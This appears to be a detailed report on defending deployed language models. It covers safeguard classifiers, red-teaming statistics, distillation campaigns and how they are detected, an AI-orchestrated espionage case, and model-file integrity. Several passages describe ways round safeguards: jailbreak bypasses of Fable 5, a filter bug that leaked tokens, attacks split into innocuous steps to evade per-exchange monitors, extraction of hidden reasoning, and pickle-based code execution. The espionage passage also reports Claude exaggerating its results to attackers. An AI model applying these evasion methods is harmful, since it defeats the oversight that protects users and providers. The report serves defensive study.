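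Google's error rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's, though they look much worse. Cyberattack requests are harder to tell from normal traffic than questions about nerve agents are. Anthropic also cut the exchanges in its probe tests to 20,000 tokens, so those results are little evidence of how its probes would handle prompts as long as Google's. Both groups found that a probe and a language model work better together than either does alone.

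OpenAI has adopted similar methods. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, GPT-5.6 has classifiers that read its activations and can pause an answer while another check determines whether to block it. A separate monitor first identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then sends them to a reasoning model that applies OpenAI's policy. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%, and that it answered 99% of safe ones. The test measures the combined effect of the model's training and any active monitors, so it cannot show which of them let the remaining high-risk prompts through.

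### What red-teaming can establish

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search only limits how easy a weakness could be to find, and that limit depends on who searched and how hard. No one found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final system in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be below about one in 66,000 with 95% confidence, and a determined group could make that many attempts. Real attempts are also not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works.

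The evidence that the final system is more robust than its predecessors is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the rate found for the older filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate for the cascade of two classifiers, they would produce one or none almost half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions after testing the first two systems, so comparisons with those systems are less certain.

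Test results also depend on the choice of attackers. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked nearly all the attacks that disguised requests in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the models' responses. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue the search after release.

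Some features of these tests make attacks look easier than they are. In Anthropic's public demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker without expert knowledge would have to follow the instructions to find out. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best entries in the 2025 bounty programme exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points for general technical detail.

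Red-teaming is good at finding faults that testing the classifier alone would miss. In 2025, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the output.

### Choosing how much to block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, since an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold should reach only low-risk material. The margin also affected honest users. When a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the system switched to a less capable model.

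Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past the safeguards despite the margin and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, based on what an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, and how easy it is to find and use.

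Better rules can reduce false alarms. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model for biology. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because its policy now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities.

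### Tasks split across many exchanges

If one step of a cyberattack reads exactly like an honest engineer's request, a monitor that checks one exchange at a time cannot block the attacker without also blocking the engineer. More training data would not help, because the evidence of harm is in the attacker's other exchanges.

Splitting a task doesn't necessarily make it much harder to complete. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, where the standard monitor missed most of the distributed attacks, an openly available model solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks by itself. When it divided the tasks among stronger models that never saw the overall goal, it solved 37% to 40% of them.

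## Extraction and misuse campaigns found in live traffic

A company can also copy a language model through many exchanges, none of which needs to look harmful. Its staff send the model ordinary tasks in coding or data analysis, save the answers and train their own model on them. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, a company does this to someone else's model without permission, usually through accounts opened under false names.

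American providers have complained about the practice for some time. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese developer DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. In 2026, providers began to explain in more detail how they find these campaigns.

### Signs of a campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt from these attacks, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might ask for this. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

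An analyst can find this kind of group the same way as the 51 near-identical loan applications in the earlier example. Repetition alone proves little, because a company that builds a product on Claude may add the same instructions to every customer's question, which also makes its traffic repetitive and narrow. But an honest company has little reason to divide that traffic among hundreds of accounts, so the analyst looks for evidence that one operator controls them all.

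Timing can provide some of that evidence. Suppose each account is busy in 5% of the 1,008 ten-minute periods in a week. Two unrelated accounts would both be busy in two or three of those periods by chance. If one program started and stopped both accounts together, they would share about 50. Honest users in one time zone overlap more than chance predicts because they work similar hours, so the analyst should compare accounts from the same region.

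Payment details and request metadata (such as the network address a request came from and the software that sent it) can also link accounts. In the traffic Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which a program spreads work across accounts to get more done and avoid detection.

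Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An employer may pay for 50 staff with one card, and students at a university may share a network address. A combination of signs is much stronger evidence than any one alone. If each of three independent signs appeared in 1% of honest accounts, only one honest account in a million would show all three. The real figure would be higher, because an employer who pays with one card probably also puts the staff on one network.

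### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic gives for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
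| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. These services run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's interface and on cloud platforms, and they replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect in each account.

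Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a switch is weak evidence by itself, because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. It is stronger evidence when hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts switch together.

Attributing a campaign to a company is harder than detecting it. An analyst can show that one operator controls a group of accounts without knowing who the operator is, and a proxy service may serve several customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group of accounts used by Alibaba, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing the whole group to one company would have produced a wrong count.

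Anthropic says it made the February attributions with high confidence and that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. The details it gives, such as metadata that led to named individuals, would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine them, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and used the report to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

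### How much each account sends

In July 2026, OpenAI found a campaign in which each account made few requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, says the operators were after "protected reasoning", the model's hidden record of how it works through a task. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, all following one extraction pattern. It had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

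The September report from Anthropic gives figures for several other campaigns, and dividing requests by accounts shows how much they varied.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in a day |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 over an unstated period |
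| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 in 20 days |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 in ten days |
| OpenAI's July case | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 in two days |

At peak, the average Alibaba account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. A limit on each account's use would catch that, but not the users in OpenAI's July case, who each sent too few queries even for a detector like VarDetect, which needs 100 from a user before it can raise an alarm. OpenAI could find them only by looking for the same pattern across accounts. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that further investigation found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts.

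According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These requests would be hard to recognise even by their content, because they came from real users doing real work and would not share a repeated template. Each account sent five or six a day. The useful evidence would therefore be in the network of accounts. Anthropic says it now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time.

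Banning one group of accounts may still not stop a campaign. Alibaba used two main groups, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

OpenAI attributes the core of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but is not sure that all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of this link. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the main burst of requests, so those requests cannot have helped train the released version. The smaller number of requests earlier in July could have helped, but OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded.

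### The joint advisory

The US government had already taken the companies' side. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models through proxy accounts. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published more detailed accusations, along with advice, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how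 the companies develop AI.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies tell providers to look for:

- use that continues around the clock, without the idle periods of a human user
- unusual ratios of subscription use to use through the programming interface
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once
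- coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts
- sudden changes in identifying metadata

Most of these would flag heavy accounts like Alibaba's, but also some honest customers, such as a start-up that runs coding agents overnight. Of these, only coordination across accounts would help much against a campaign in which each user sends four requests.

Some of the advisory's dates conflict. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* also dates OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 to August. The agencies say that DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so neither model could have helped to train the original version. The agencies may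 have meant the updated versions of its models that DeepSeek released later that year, but then the period they give is too short.

The entry for Moonshot is odd in other ways. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the company's more powerful Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. Moonshot also had little time, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and suspended it for more than two weeks before K3 came out in mid-July. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out or did not have. Still, these problems make the lists an unreliable guide to which models were used to train which, though they do not undermine the broader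 finding that the campaigns took place.

### Giving suspects worse answers

The agencies also advise providers to make answers less useful to suspected distillers. A provider could vary its answers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach the same correct result in different ways, make their style inconsistent, or switch the suspect to a weaker model without saying so. The idea is that the distiller keeps paying for data that will train a poor copy, whereas a ban would only prompt it to open another account.

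Such secrecy is risky for anyone flagged by mistake. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a monitor that catches 90% of those with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. About 68% of the flags would be correct, compared with 8% in the earlier example, because fraudulent accounts are more common here. But about 10,000 honest customers would get worse answers and not know why. If they lost their accounts instead, they could appeal, which would help the provider measure its mistakes. When the answers are only slightly worse, they might just conclude that the model is not very good, and the provider would not find out that it had flagged them wrongly.

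Many honest customers could resemble distillers. For example, a researcher testing a model may send thousands of prompts in the same format on a narrow subject. Distillation can also be legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others offer tools for customers to train their own versions of models, and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates safety work among leading developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that it does not want to discourage legitimate use, including authorised distillation.

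The agencies recommend that when providers change a model's answers, they tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators. But a provider can't notify evaluators it doesn't know about, such as those who test a model from an ordinary account to see what customers get, and secretly altered answers could make their published results wrong.

The method may also not work well. The advisory says that some distillers have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures, so altered answers have to spoil the training while still passing those checks. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) described defences against distillation as "fragmented and unevaluated" and set up a common test for nine versions of defences that alter or restrict a model's output. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to answers, but strengthening this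 protection can make the answers less accurate for everyone.

### New defences in October and November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning, which is more valuable than final answers to someone training a copy because it contains intermediate steps that the answers leave out. Final answers can also train a copy, but providers cannot hide them from customers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes an internal OpenAI study in which models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it.

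On 12 October, Anthropic announced that its new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic put the false-positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

The defence has three parts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts. It blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, similar to the cascades that screen for weapons questions. It also bans persistent abusers, caps their use or bills them for blocked requests. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result.

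The 90% to 99% figure comes from real attackers, so it is more relevant than a laboratory test but harder to interpret. Anthropic can count extracted reasoning only when it recognises the extraction, so if some distillers switched to a method it does not recognise, the measured amount would fall even if the real amount did not. The range is also wide. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as tokens, a 90% cut in a campaign of 150 million exchanges would leave 15 million, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns together, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million.

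In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a test in which automated attackers, adapting their methods as they went, tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning produced for the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The results combine six attacking models, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI had trained the newer model to refuse such requests, added classifiers for prompts and answers, and restricted the reuse of reasoning between conversations, models and organisations.

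If these rates applied to each request, a campaign of 16,000 requests for earlier reasoning would have succeeded about 8,600 times against the old system and 32 times against the new one. A real campaign might do better. Anthropic describes one developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method. Nearly all failed, but the developer then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. So even when the average success rate is low, the provider has to find and block the few methods that work before anyone uses them at scale.

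Some of the new restrictions also affect honest developers. Anthropic stops new API accounts from changing the messages before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, and OpenAI discards later reasoning if someone changes earlier messages. Developers may need to redesign software that shortens or corrects old messages to save money.

### A cyberattack from first flag to ban

Investigations of other kinds of misuse begin similarly but rely on different evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or checking a password, that each looked legitimate by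 itself.

The deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. At the campaign's peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human operator could have made them.

Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

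The investigators could not rely on the exchanges alone, because Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. It is easier to confirm that GTG-1002 broke into a particular company than that a particular set of exchanges improved Kimi or Qwen. A break-in can leave evidence in the victim's systems, whereas a rival's engineers might have achieved the same model performance without distillation.

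In another case, a China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. Most of the studio's accounts came from proxy networks, which Anthropic says it often disrupts through its broader detection of account abuse.

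### Sharing indicators between companies

A provider sees only the requests that reach its own models, and a distiller can use several providers at once. In one campaign described by Anthropic, Zhipu took answers about cybersecurity from another American developer's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so each company would have seen only part of the operation. Google has also been targeted. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, a single distillation campaign sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests.

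Companies therefore exchange indicators, details that can help others recognise the same operator. The joint advisory suggests sharing network addresses, domain names, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI sent its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, and it also shares indicators with other providers.

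Shared indicators go out of date because a proxy service can change its addresses and payment cards. They can also be wrong. If one provider mistakenly lists the address of a university or an honest reseller, several others may restrict the same people, who would have no easy way to trace the error. A provider can reduce this risk by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate rather than to ban.

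### Costs to privacy and to honest customers

To find coordinated accounts, a provider must keep and compare records of what customers send. When distillers relay other people's requests, those records include data from people who never chose to deal with the provider. Anthropic says that traffic from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. One Moonshot user had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person for analysis. A request relayed by DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

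Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that the Chinese companies mishandled their users' data, which is fair if its account is correct. The cases also show how much an investigator at an AI company can learn about strangers. Anthropic's report describes the person under surveillance, the organisations involved and the likely military connection of the user who made the request. Some business customers pay to have the provider keep none of their data. Anthropic says that researchers in sensitive areas of biology avoided its controls partly by abusing such arrangements, and argues that detecting misuse requires keeping some data.

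Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This would inconvenience travellers and people who use a private network for safety. The checks may also be less effective than they sound, because Anthropic's report describes criminals who trick people into completing identity checks and then take over the verified sessions.

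A key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, and stolen keys make it hard for the provider to decide whom to ban. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and mixed the requests with those customers' traffic. If the provider cancels a stolen key, the attacker has to find another, but the customer's product may stop working.

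### Denials, and complaints about American developers

China's commerce ministry rejected the joint advisory on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said it was too soon to judge if Moonshot had used his company's models in this way. Z.ai did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims.

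The ministry is right that distillation can be legitimate, and the American agencies agree. The dispute is about permission and fraud. Using thousands of false identities and stolen cards to get around a ban is different from distilling one's own model. The denials would be more convincing if they addressed specific evidence, such as the metadata that Anthropic says led to individual researchers. Anthropic would make that easier by releasing some of that evidence.

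Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on other people's work without asking. Engadget made this complaint in its headline *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Such conduct weakens the companies' moral case but has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened.

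It is unclear whether distillation is theft in the legal sense. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks that distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to support a successful trade-secret claim under current US law. Distillers often break a provider's terms of service, but if every such breach were theft, the word would cover almost anything. LawAI puts more weight on whether the distiller used false identities or otherwise got around access limits. Evidence about accounts and payments is therefore useful in court as well as for detection.

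### How much goes undetected

All these reports cover only the campaigns that providers detected, so they might miss one that used few accounts, varied its prompts and paid with genuine cards.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic attributed 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks to Alibaba, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's September report gives more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, a rise in the daily average from about 690,000 to about 1.6 million. Alibaba may have sent more requests, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising them. The figures for DeepSeek rose even more, from 150,000 exchanges in the February report to 12.1 million in 14 days of July, and the later campaign included requests relayed from DeepSeek's customers.

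Some cases are also found by accident or through outsiders. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company. Without the tip, the operation might have continued longer and would not have appeared in the statistics.

A provider could estimate how many fraudulent accounts it misses by comparing two detection methods, as biologists do when estimating animal populations. Suppose one method looks for repeated prompts and finds 10,000 fraudulent accounts. Another looks at payments and finds 8,000, including 4,000 that the first also found. The first method has therefore found half of the second method's accounts. If the methods are independent, it has probably found about half of all fraudulent accounts, so the total is about 20,000. Together the two methods have found 14,000, which leaves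 about 6,000 undetected. The true number is probably higher, because both methods easily catch careless operators and may miss the same careful ones.

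## Hashes, signatures and version records for model artifacts

Monitoring requests and accounts does not protect an operator from someone who can change the model's files. An employee who edits a bank's scoring program does not need crafted inputs or false accounts, and may profit from the change with a single application. To catch this, the bank has to know exactly which files it approved and compare them with the files it is running.

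### What belongs in one version

A credit decision depends on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the feature pipeline that prepares the inputs, the scoring code that turns them into a decision, and the configuration, including the cut-off score. A language model also needs its tokenizer (the file that defines how to split text into tokens), its standing instructions and any index of documents it searches. To explain later why it used a particular model, the operator needs the data snapshot and code used for training, the evaluation results, and the names of the people who approved the release.

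A version number for each part is not enough, because the parts depend on one another. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a search index, which works only with the model that converted its documents into numbers. An operator who updates that model but keeps the old index gets worse results and no error message. A bank would have the same problem if its pipeline began to report monthly income while its scorecard was still built for annual income.

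Cesarano and Monperrus therefore want a single file that pins the version of every component, as programmers already do for software libraries. They also want to record policy decisions, because lowering the pass mark on a release test can change which model reaches customers even if the data and training stay the same. They want every response tagged with the component versions that produced it. If answers got worse during a fortnight in which the operator rebuilt its index, tightened a filter and edited its prompt, the tags would help the operator identify which change was responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus found no mainstream serving software that tags responses this way.

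### Why a lost training history stays lost

A programmer who loses a compiled program can usually rebuild it from the source code, but repeating a large model's training procedure on the same machines produces different weights. This is partly because computers round the result of each calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the small differences compound over millions of training steps.

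So an operator cannot check a claimed training history by repeating the training, or reconstruct a missing one. It has to record the data, settings and software during training. A small logistic regression is easier to check, because refitting it to the same data should give almost the same coefficients. But the bank still needs that data, and a live customer database changes every day as people repay, move house and correct mistakes.

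### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits (usually written as 64 characters) whether the file is a short script or a 140-gigabyte model. Any change to the file produces a different digest, and no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. The bank can store the digest of an approved file and recompute it before each use to check that the file has not changed.

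Checking a model file against a stored hash digest does not reveal tampering if the attacker can replace both. One remedy is a message authentication code, such as HMAC, which is computed from the file and a secret key. Nobody can produce a matching code without the key, but anyone who can check the code also has the key and could forge a new one.

With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign the file's digest, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The checker still has to know whose key it is, so a certificate is used to tie the public key to a person or organisation.

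### Transparency logs

A thief with the private key can sign files too. A transparency log makes this easier to discover. It is a shared list of signatures that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones without being noticed. If someone at the bank checks the log, they can find signatures in the bank's name that nobody there made.

These logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. The log computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one digest, the root, is left. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular signature, the log's operator supplies about 20 digests, one for each level of the tree. The checker uses them to recompute the root.

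Sigstore, an open-source signing service, keeps such a log. In its "keyless" mode, a developer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file. Anyone who checks the signature must specify the identity and login provider they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The developer has no long-lived key to lose, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign files as the developer.

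### Provenance records

A provenance record lists the data, code and steps that produced an artifact. In-toto is a widely used format for these records, in which each party signs a statement about its own step and identifies the files by their digests. The bank's data team could sign for the snapshot, the training system for the weights and the release team for the finished package. An auditor could follow the matching digests from one statement to the next. SLSA, a related framework, grades how trustworthy the process is. At its lowest build level, the producer only has to supply a record. The next level requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the one above that also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the steps that developers can edit.

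Cesarano and Monperrus argue that, for trained models, these records only shift trust elsewhere, because an attacker who controls the training cluster can plant a backdoor and still obtain a valid record. Repeating the training would not reveal the tampering, since an honest run would also produce different weights. They suggest separating training from the predictable steps, such as preparing data and converting files, so that outsiders can repeat those steps and need to trust only the training.

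*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested this on one such step, quantization. People who run open models on their own computers mostly use quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. A third party usually makes the copy, so the original developer's signature does not cover it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for these copies. None recorded enough about the build environment for someone else to repeat the conversion and verify the result, although the source weights and calibration data appeared to be available for 148.

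They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, but the model cards gave enough information for only one. Once they also knew the precision chosen for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they could reproduce seven of the eight exactly on ordinary x86 processors. Fixing the compiler setting hardly affected quality in the one model where they measured it. Publishers could therefore make many of these files checkable by recording a little more about how they made them. Publishers would also have to release their calibration data, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate one calibration file exactly, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

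### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A model release can contain dozens of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for signing them together. The signer makes a manifest that lists every file with its digest, then signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model does not change. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a layout in which the manifest is an in-toto statement, an envelope joins it to the signature, and an outer bundle adds the material needed to check both.

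Signers can use ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore's keyless mode. OpenSSF provides a tool that handles models of any type and size. NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue this way, so a customer can check the weights, configuration and tokenizer as a unit.

Signing the whole release is important because an attacker may not need to change the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's text before it reaches a language model. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the operator checks all of it when the model runs.

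### Registries, bills of materials and audit logs

A model registry stores the versions of a model and records which one is approved and in use. An operator can use it to return to an earlier version, but this is only as safe as the registry's permissions. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) examined Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. At the time, any organisation member with write access could alter any of the organisation's models.

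A bill of materials for AI is an inventory of a model's components, such as its base model, data sets and software libraries. It is most useful when a component turns out to be bad. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but no software linked the data set to those models. Cesarano and Monperrus say that current bills of materials would solve only part of this problem, because the inventories describe individual artifacts without connecting them across organisations.

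An audit log records events such as approvals, deployments and decisions. To make it append-only in practice, the operator can include the digest of the previous entry in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 500, its digest changes, and so do the digests of all later entries. An insider who controls the entire log could recompute them all or delete the most recent entries. The operator should therefore send the latest digest regularly to someone outside the insider's reach, such as an external auditor.

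### Files that run code when loaded

With some file formats, opening a model file can be enough to run an attacker's code, even before the model makes a prediction. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object instead of just its contents. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that these instructions can import a function and call it. In a simple attack, the file imports the function that runs system commands and passes it a command chosen by the attacker.

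Data-only formats avoid this because they cannot express such an instruction. A safetensors file, for example, contains a header that describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) mentions a weakness similar to pickle's in Keras, a machine-learning library that lets a saved model include custom code. Even a safe format does not prevent a backdoor in the weights.

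Operators who must use pickle files can load them with a restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, which permits only functions on an approved list. Restricted loaders can also fail on harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, failed on 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

Scanners inspect the file before anyone loads it, but the one Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in the same study. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows how a file uses each function instead of judging the function by its name. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one file in 1,000 were malicious, the scanner would still raise about seven false alarms for each malicious file it caught.

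Measurements of how common pickle is depend on which models researchers count. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered about two million models on the site, including old and little-used ones, and found that only 6.6% of those released with weights used safetensors. New, popular models seem to be much safer than the rest.

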